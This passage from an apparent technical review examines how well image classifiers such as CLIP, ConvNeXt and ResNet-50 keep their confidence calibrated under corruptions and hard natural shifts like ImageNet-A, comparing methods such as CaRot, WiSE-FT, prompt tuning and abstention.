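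It is uncertain how far this applies to adversarially filtered photographs or images with misleading backgrounds. Models often fail on the same images in these cases, and an ensemble can lower its confidence only if its members give different wrong answers. Zou and colleagues compared ACE with an ensemble only on corruptions. At the highest severity, the ensemble had an ECE of 0.088, and ACE with a spline had an ECE of 0.048.

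### How fine-tuning damages calibration

Fine-tuning can cause the same overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found in networks trained from scratch. It keeps increasing the margin between the correct class's logit and the others on the training images, and the model may then give a wrong class an equally large margin on unfamiliar images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* found signs of this on classes outside the tuning set, where ECE was higher when the margins varied more.

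CaRot tries to limit the damage during fine-tuning. Like FLYP, it keeps CLIP's matching of images with captions, to which Oh and colleagues add two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{match}} + 0.2\,\lVert W^{\top}W - I \rVert^2 + 1.5\,L_{\text{distil}}$$

W is the last layer of the image encoder, and I is the identity matrix. The middle term pushes the columns of W towards being perpendicular and equal in length, which keeps the features from collapsing into a few directions. The last term penalises differences between the model's probabilities and those of a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly moving average of the weights being trained. If the teacher gives "wolf" a moderate probability as the caption for a photograph of a dog, this penalty discourages the model from becoming certain of "dog".

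Oh and colleagues motivate the two terms with a theorem that bounds calibration error on shifted images. One part of the bound is d/σ, where d is the number of features and σ is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix. Because the features are scaled to have a variance of 1, σ cannot exceed 1, so this part is at least d, while calibration error itself cannot exceed 1. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the two terms, but it guarantees nothing about a real network, and the case for CaRot rests on the experiments.

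For the mid-sized CLIP ViT-B/16, fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set, they were as follows:

| Version of CLIP | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-A ECE | ImageNet-A ECE, temperature-scaled | ObjectNet ECE | ObjectNet ECE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 49.95% | 0.097 | – | 0.078 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 44.01% | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.275 | 0.182 |
| LP-FT | 49.31% | 0.205 | 0.145 | 0.212 | 0.143 |
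| Lipsum-FT | 49.90% | 0.129 | 0.145 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
| CaRot | 51.60% | 0.124 | 0.152 | 0.108 | 0.137 |

CaRot has less than half the ECE of standard fine-tuning on both sets and is also more accurate, but zero-shot CLIP is still better calibrated. Temperature scaling fitted on ImageNet improves the calibration of the two worst-calibrated versions and worsens that of Lipsum-FT and CaRot. The latter two were probably underconfident on ordinary images, so the correction raised their confidence everywhere. The published zero-shot figures after temperature scaling are identical to those of another method, FLYP. This looks like a copying error, so the figures can't be used to judge how temperature scaling affects zero-shot CLIP.

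Nearly all of CaRot's improvement in calibration comes from the teacher. Averaged over five shifted test sets, ECE was 0.184 when training only matched images with captions, 0.180 with the constraint on W added, and 0.077 with the teacher added instead. Adding both gave 0.079, with slightly higher accuracy. On ObjectNet, replacing the teacher with ordinary label smoothing raised ECE from 0.108 to 0.199.

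A stronger pull towards the teacher lowered ECE further on the hard sets, to 0.103 on ImageNet-A and 0.083 on ObjectNet, but raised it on ImageNet from 0.047 to 0.063. CaRot helped less with a small CLIP model built on a ResNet-50. That model's ECE on ImageNet-A was 0.344 with CaRot, compared with 0.205 zero-shot and 0.469 after standard fine-tuning.

Averaging the weights of the zero-shot model and the standard fine-tuned one, a method called WiSE-FT, needs no further training. It cut ECE from 0.300 to 0.151 on ImageNet-A and from 0.275 to 0.153 on ObjectNet. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on ImageNet-A, to 51.93%, and slightly on ImageNet. Oh and colleagues chose the mixing proportion by its ECE on ImageNet, so they needed no hard images to choose it. WiSE-FT seems the obvious method to try first for someone who already has both sets of weights.

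### Prompt tuning on ImageNet-A

The method in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* works during prompt tuning, with 16 labelled images per class. For each training image it takes the lead m of the correct logit over its strongest rival, and adds

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\alpha\,\text{mean}(m) + \beta\,\text{Var}(m)$$

to the loss. Here α and β are fixed weights. The first part counters underconfidence on the tuning classes, and the second discourages a few extreme leads. Another term keeps the mean and covariance of the tuned text vectors close to those of the original CLIP. The prompt-tuning study adds it because wider leads can also make wrong answers on new classes more confident.

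MaPLe's ECE on ImageNet-A was 2.52% without these terms and 2.21% with them, while its accuracy fell from 68.31% to 67.86%. Two earlier corrections gave ECEs of about 7%. The improvement over plain MaPLe is too small to mean much, since chance alone moves measured accuracy by about half a point on 7,500 images.

These very low ECEs are also hard to compare with CaRot's. Both studies use CLIP ViT-B/16, yet the accuracy here is about 18 points above the zero-shot figure that Oh and colleagues report, which is a large gain to expect from prompt tuning. A different or shorter list of classes might explain it. The study also reports separate results for tuning classes and new classes, but the two sets of ImageNet-A figures are almost identical, which would be unlikely if they came from different images. Prompt tuning did not ruin calibration in this test, but the results don't establish that it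 is safer than fine-tuning all the weights.

### Abstention needs a good ranking

Abstention depends on how well confidence ranks errors below correct answers, and most recalibration does little to improve this ranking. Temperature scaling cannot change the order of images by confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are more. Suppose one image has a single serious competing class, 1 logit behind the top class, and another has ten, each 4 logits behind. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.85 at T = 1, but 0.62 and 0.42 at T = 2, so their order reverses. Fitting T does not ensure that such changes move more errors to the bottom of the ranking. Ensembles, weight averaging and different training have more potential to improve the ranking because they change the predictions themselves.

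The direct test is accuracy at a fixed response rate. Sahoo and colleagues report it for Waterbirds and NICO++, where abstention lowered overall error but did not always help the worst group. The comparisons of ACE, CaRot and prompt tuning on ImageNet-A and CaRot's results on ObjectNet include only ECE and accuracy over all images. Accuracy over all images does little to determine accuracy at a fixed response rate. CaRot is right on 51.6% of ImageNet-A, so if it answered only the half of the images it was most confident about, its accuracy on them could be anything from 3% to 100%.

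ECE adds a different kind of information. If a model answers a share r of the images, and the cut-off falls between two of the bins used for ECE, then

$$|\text{accuracy} - \text{mean confidence}| \le \frac{\text{ECE}}{r}$$

on the images it answers. At a response rate of 50% on ImageNet-A, the accuracy of the accepted answers lies within 25 points of their mean confidence for CaRot and within 60 points for standard fine-tuning. Better calibration thus gives a user a better idea of how accurate the accepted answers are, even if it doesn't make them any more accurate.

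Instead of abstaining, a model can return several possible labels. In *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of building such sets of labels, choosing thresholds on ImageNet so that a target share of sets would contain the right label. One method, APS, adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability passes the threshold. It met or nearly met the target on ImageNet-A and three other ImageNet variants. RAPS, a version that penalises large sets, often missed the target, and with CLIP on ImageNet-A, the share of its sets that contained the right label varied greatly from class to class.

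This was an unusual test of shift because the researchers had trained each model's final layer on the same variant they later used for testing. The models had therefore already learned from hard photographs, and only the thresholds came from ordinary ones.

APS achieves its coverage by producing large sets. In a separate test, where CLIP had no such training, the sets contained an average of 19.2 labels over the ImageNet variants. Better calibration can make them larger. On ordinary ImageNet, a temperature of 1.1 lowered CLIP's ECE from 2.7% to 1.6% but increased the average APS set from 9.5 labels to 11.1. A reviewer could use a short list of candidates, but a list of 19 is not much better than an abstention. Fillioux and colleagues measured the size and coverage of the sets, which do not show how accurate the models would be if they answered only when the set contained a single label.

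## Whether graceful degradation on corruptions carries over to hard shifts

Researchers have tested confidence on corrupted images far more often than on hard photographs, so it is tempting to infer one result from the other. Few people spell the argument out, although Minderer and colleagues come close when they hope that good calibration will extend to unanticipated shifts. It needs three premises:

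1. Under synthetic corruption, the confidence of large pretrained models falls roughly in line with their accuracy.
2. Models that do well on corrupted images also do well on natural shifts.
3. Hard shifts affect confidence in the same way as corruptions do.

If all three premises hold, the same models should also stay roughly calibrated on hard photographs. The first is approximately true for the best model families, although most of them drift somewhat towards overconfidence as corruption gets worse. The other two are more doubtful.

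### Ranking, level and method

"Carries over" can refer to the ranking of models, the level of calibration error, or the benefit of a training method. Suppose models A and B have ECEs of 0.02 and 0.05 on corrupted images, and 0.15 and 0.30 on hard photographs. The ranking carries over because A is better calibrated on both, but the level does not, since A's error is more than seven times as large on the photographs. A corruption test would help someone choose between A and B, but would mislead them about how far to trust A. If a new training method lowers B's ECE on corrupted images to 0.03 but leaves it at 0.30 on the photographs, the method's benefit has not carried over.

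Minderer and colleagues' evidence is mostly about how models rank on calibration, but their hope is about how well calibrated the models will be. They support that hope partly by analogy with earlier results on accuracy.

A model's level of calibration on ordinary images often fails to carry over to hard shifts. For example, zero-shot CLIP's ECE was far higher on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, and lower accuracy did not explain the whole rise. Comparing hard images with corrupted images of matched accuracy would be a more direct test, but none of the studies discussed so far does this.

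### Methods that help with corruptions

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether data augmentation raises accuracy on ImageNet-A. They kept the ResNet-50 architecture and changed how they trained it:

| Training | What it does | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 2.17% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on small, deliberately harmful pixel changes | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Repaints photographs with the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
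| AugMix | Blends several altered copies of one image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Hides part of the image | 4.4% |
| MoEx | Swaps feature statistics between images | 5.5% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |

Style transfer greatly improves accuracy on corrupted images, but it added only 0.13 points on these hard photographs. AugMix, which also does well on synthetic shifts, added 1.6. These small gains are evidence against the assumption that a method that helps with corruptions will also help with hard photographs.

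The test is harsh, though, because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and every method started from a ResNet-50. Even after Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, it got less than 2% of the remaining images right. Augmentation may therefore have failed partly because ResNet-50 could hardly improve on this set by any method, although pretraining the same architecture on about 14 million labelled images did raise its accuracy to 11.41%.

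The augmentation experiments measured only accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues plotted calibration on ImageNet-A for larger networks and networks with self-attention, but not for the augmentations. Mixup and CutMix train on blended labels, which discourages extreme probabilities, so they could have made the mistakes less confident while barely reducing their number.

There is some direct evidence about confidence from a related test. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained networks to spread their probabilities evenly on images of pure noise. One version of the training, CEDA, uses random noise images. The other, ACET, also searches near each noise image for the variant that gets the highest confidence. The figures below are mean confidences for a network that sorts small photographs into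 the ten CIFAR-10 classes:

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.744 |

With ten classes, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence, so both methods fully solved the problem on noise. They also helped a lot with house numbers. They changed almost nothing on the three sets of photographs that look most like the training images, even though nearly every answer there must be wrong because the photographs show things outside the ten classes. The networks are small and old, and pure noise is more extreme than a noisy photograph. Even so, a fix for confidence on synthetic images clearly did not extend to sharp photographs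 in this case.

### Whether the ranking of models carries over

A more accurate model usually does better on every test set. To find out whether robustness to corruption says anything beyond that, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

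where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary images, acc₂ its accuracy on shifted ones, and β(acc₁) the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy tend to reach. If networks with 80% on ImageNet typically get 68% on a new set, a network with 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Among the models trained with extra data or a special method for robustness, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. Comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Some corruptions, such as blur and changed brightness, were better predictors than others, but models trained on those corruptions were not much more robust to natural shifts.

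This result is weaker evidence against the second premise than it appears. Most rankings agree because of ordinary accuracy, and effective robustness removes that influence. Someone who picks the model with the highest accuracy on corrupted images will often pick a good one for natural images too. There is also little effective robustness to predict on ImageNetV2, where even the most robust of the highly accurate models were only about 2 points above the trend.

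Methods based on synthetic changes did help on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. A combination of AugMix and another augmentation, DeepAugment, had an effective robustness of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model had 22.7. Renditions change texture and style, much as these training methods do. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, and adversarial training lowered accuracy there. Whether a method carries over seems to depend on what the new images have in common with the synthetic ones, so knowing that a shift is "natural" is not enough to predict it.

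Taori and colleagues stress that training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts. The gains were small and uneven, and one network trained on 300 million images fell 0.23 points below the trend on ImageNetV2. They concluded that even 1,000 times more data is far from closing the accuracy gaps. That is now out of date for ImageNet-A, where encoders such as DINOv3 come close to their ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

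Accuracy on ImageNet-A also follows a different pattern from accuracy on the unfiltered sets. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ordinary images goes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. This makes the small gains from augmentation even less impressive, because at that rate an improvement of about 0.2 points on ordinary images would account for all of AugMix's gain, and 0.6 points for all of CutMix's.

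### Straight lines and their exceptions

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, make the best case that models keep their ranking under shift. They plotted accuracy on ordinary images against accuracy on shifted ones for thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, with both axes on a probit scale. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ordinary training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

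The lines relate accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on shifted ones, while the second premise relates accuracy on corrupted images to accuracy on natural ones. The lines imply this second relationship if both fit well. When ordinary accuracy explains 99% of the variation on each of two shifted sets, the correlation between those two sets must be at least 0.98. But for small photographs with Gaussian noise, a standard corruption, the line explained only 44% of the variation. If the natural set still had a fit of 99%, the correlation between the noisy and natural sets would lie between 0.59 and 0.74, so many pairs of models could change order between them.

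The noise result may arise because the noise lacks the pattern of correlations between pixels found in real photographs. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise that pattern, the fit rose from 44% to 93%. They also note that results for every corruption fell closer to a straight line on ImageNet than on the smaller photographs, so the problem may be less severe for the models of interest here. Their other exception is a natural shift to tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%.

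*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ranking of models can reverse under shift. When training labels are noisy and the data contain nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class, models that are more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on shifted data. Spurious cues can have the same effect by overshadowing the features that define the class. The paper also proves a lower bound on a linear classifier's error under shift. Large image collections have both noisy labels and spurious cues, so these conditions are plausible. However, the proof does not show that the ranking reverses for large pretrained models, and the near-perfect positive linear relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 is evidence that it often doesn't.

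These results all concern accuracy. Two models can both score 80% on ordinary images and 60% on shifted ones, while one has a mean confidence of 0.60 on the shifted images and the other 0.85. The evidence on confidence is mixed. In Hekler and colleagues' comparison, the three newer networks held their calibration better than the older ones on both corruptions and ImageNet-A, so the ranking of the two generations carried over. But fine-tuning alone can change a ranking, at least between ordinary and hard images, as the reversal between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP on ObjectNet showed.

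### Weakened evidence and misleading evidence

The third premise depends on what a shift does to a network's scores. Suppose a two-class classifier scores the right class 4 points higher than the wrong one on a clear photograph, which gives a confidence of 0.98. If blur removes detail and shrinks that lead to 1, confidence falls to 0.73. The answer is still right, but the lower confidence is appropriate because a little more blur could change it.

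Now suppose that the photograph is sharp but has a misleading background. The object gives the right class a score of 2, and the background gives the wrong class a score of 5. Because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores, the network picks the wrong class with a confidence of 0.95, even though nothing has weakened the evidence for the right class. These numbers are invented, but they show how one network could respond sensibly to blur and badly to a misleading cue.

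The same contrast appears in a simple model that Miller and colleagues use to explain their straight lines. Each image is a point in d dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian centered at μ for one class and −μ for the other. The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where α shrinks the useful signal and βΔ adds a displacement in the direction Δ. If Δ is random and d is large, the displacement has almost no effect, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that a linear classifier uses, and accuracy follows a line. If someone who knows the classifier chooses Δ, the linear relationship can break down completely.

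Miller and colleagues analyse only accuracy, but their model also gives confidence. Take a calibrated linear classifier whose scores t have a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−2|t|)). Averaging over many images gives:

| Shift | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 0.84 | 0 |
| Signal halved | 69.1% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
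| Signal reversed | 15.9% | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Halving the signal lowers confidence by 5 points and accuracy by 15. A temperature of 2 would recalibrate the classifier, which resembles the pattern on ImageNet-C, where the best temperature rises with corruption severity. Reversing the signal moves the scores to the wrong side of zero but keeps them equally far from it, so the distribution of confidence values doesn't change. No temperature can correct this, because accuracy is now below 0.5 and confidence with two classes can't go that low.

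Real hard shifts fall between these cases. Adversarial filtering resembles a displacement chosen by someone who knows the classifier, since ImageNet-A consists of images selected because a network misclassified them. The resemblance holds for other models only to the extent that they share that network's errors. A misleading background displaces the image along a direction the classifier uses, even without an adversary, because training has already tied the background to a class.

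### What happens to real networks far from their training data

The best evidence that networks become less confident on unfamiliar images comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions move towards the best single prediction it could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, this is the frequency of each class in the training data. With 200 equally common classes, each class would get a probability of 0.005.

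They measured each shift by training a simple detector to tell the new images from the training images, and measured how far the network's predictions were from the constant. With K equally common classes, this distance is log K minus the entropy of the prediction. For 200 classes, it is 5.3 when the network puts all its probability on one class and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. On the eight datasets in the main test, the easier the new images were to detect, the closer the predictions were to the constant. The shifts included corrupted photographs, drawings and new subtypes of familiar animals and objects.

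Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's internal features. Later layers respond strongly to a narrow range of patterns, and unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside that range. The features of these inputs shrink from layer to layer, until the network's fixed terms, which don't depend on the image, dominate the output. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet behaved the same way on drawings and renditions.

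Kang and colleagues found two exceptions that matter more here than the rule. When they changed images of handwritten digits to mislead a network, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved further from the constant. The second exception was a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. Blur pushed its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, made it predict higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Synthetic corruptions can therefore also introduce misleading evidence.

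Some hard shifts mostly weaken the evidence. When Alcorn and colleagues turned familiar objects to random poses, Inception-v3's confidence fell sharply, though less than its accuracy. Tiny or partly hidden objects may have a similar effect. Misleading cues can instead produce confident errors, such as the "flagpole" predictions on Neuhaus and colleagues' pictures of US flags. Even so, pictures containing only the cue usually got lower class probabilities than genuine pictures of the class. The third premise is more plausible for odd viewpoints than for misleading backgrounds, and whether an image is synthetic or natural is a poor guide to whether the premise holds.

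Kang and colleagues did not test ImageNet-A or measure calibration. Predictions can move towards the constant on average while the model still makes very confident errors on a minority of images. The paper's measure of shift also depends on how easily a detector can recognise the new images as new. A sharp photograph of a familiar animal against a familiar background may be hard to detect as new, and the hypothesis then gives no reason to expect lower confidence.

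They also tried to use the effect by giving a network the option to abstain and training it to predict a reward of 1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the answer has more than an 80% chance of being right. With ten classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network that drifts towards the constant answer will abstain. The network abstained more often as the shift grew, including on new subtypes of animals and objects. But it was compared with an ordinary classifier that had no option to abstain, which was easy to beat. A fairer comparison would have been the same classifier with a confidence threshold fitted on ordinary images.

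### The theorem about confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues appear to prove the opposite. Their theorem covers networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If we multiply an image x by a growing number a, it eventually stays in one region, where the logit for class k is

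$$z_k = a\,\langle v_k, x\rangle + c_k$$

for some fixed v_k and c_k. The lead of the top class grows in proportion to a, so for almost every x the confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because dividing the lead by a fixed number only delays its growth.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because it assumes unbounded inputs and pixel values are bounded. For the CIFAR-10 network, multiplying a noise image by about 8 typically produced a confidence of 99.9%, but most images scaled this way fall outside the valid pixel range. When the researchers clipped the scaled images back into that range, 99.9% of them still got a confidence above 95%. These clipped images are valid inputs, but they look like harsh noise rather than photographs.

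The two papers agree better on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell from 0.949 on its own test images to between 0.74 and 0.83 on noise and unrelated pictures, which is the direction that Kang and colleagues describe. But confidence fell by at most about 21 points while accuracy fell by about 91, because the network was right on 91% of the test images and almost no answer can be right on the unrelated pictures.

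### Whether underconfident models have enough room for both

Hard shifts and corruptions act differently, but the best reply to these doubts is that a model that starts out underconfident can tolerate some of either before it becomes overconfident.

ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on ImageNet-A, a severe test. The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested started further from overconfidence than the older ones and moved less toward it under shift. These results are evidence that the level of calibration can carry over to hard shifts. Misleading cues don't undermine this evidence, since ImageNet-A contains many of them.

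The reply works less well for confident errors on individual images. We can infer little from room on average about the photograph with scores of 2 and 5. Doubling the classifier's temperature lowers its confidence in the wrong answer from 0.95 to 0.82. But it lowers confidence in a right answer with a lead of 3 by the same amount, so no threshold can separate the two at either temperature. The change corrects the average without identifying the mistakes. Underconfidence on average can also hide overconfidence on rare groups.

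Users also have a reason to correct underconfidence, because an underconfident model sends too many ordinary images for review. Temperature scaling corrects it with little compute but worsens calibration on ImageNet-A. A developer who leaves the model underconfident accepts poorer calibration on ordinary images in return for protection against shifts that may be rare.

It is also unclear how many models are underconfident on ordinary images. Hekler and colleagues found this in three networks of modest size, and two of them lost their unusual robustness after fine-tuning on photographs of skin lesions. CLIP models tend to start out overconfident, so the reply applies to them only if their confidence is first lowered below their accuracy on ordinary images.
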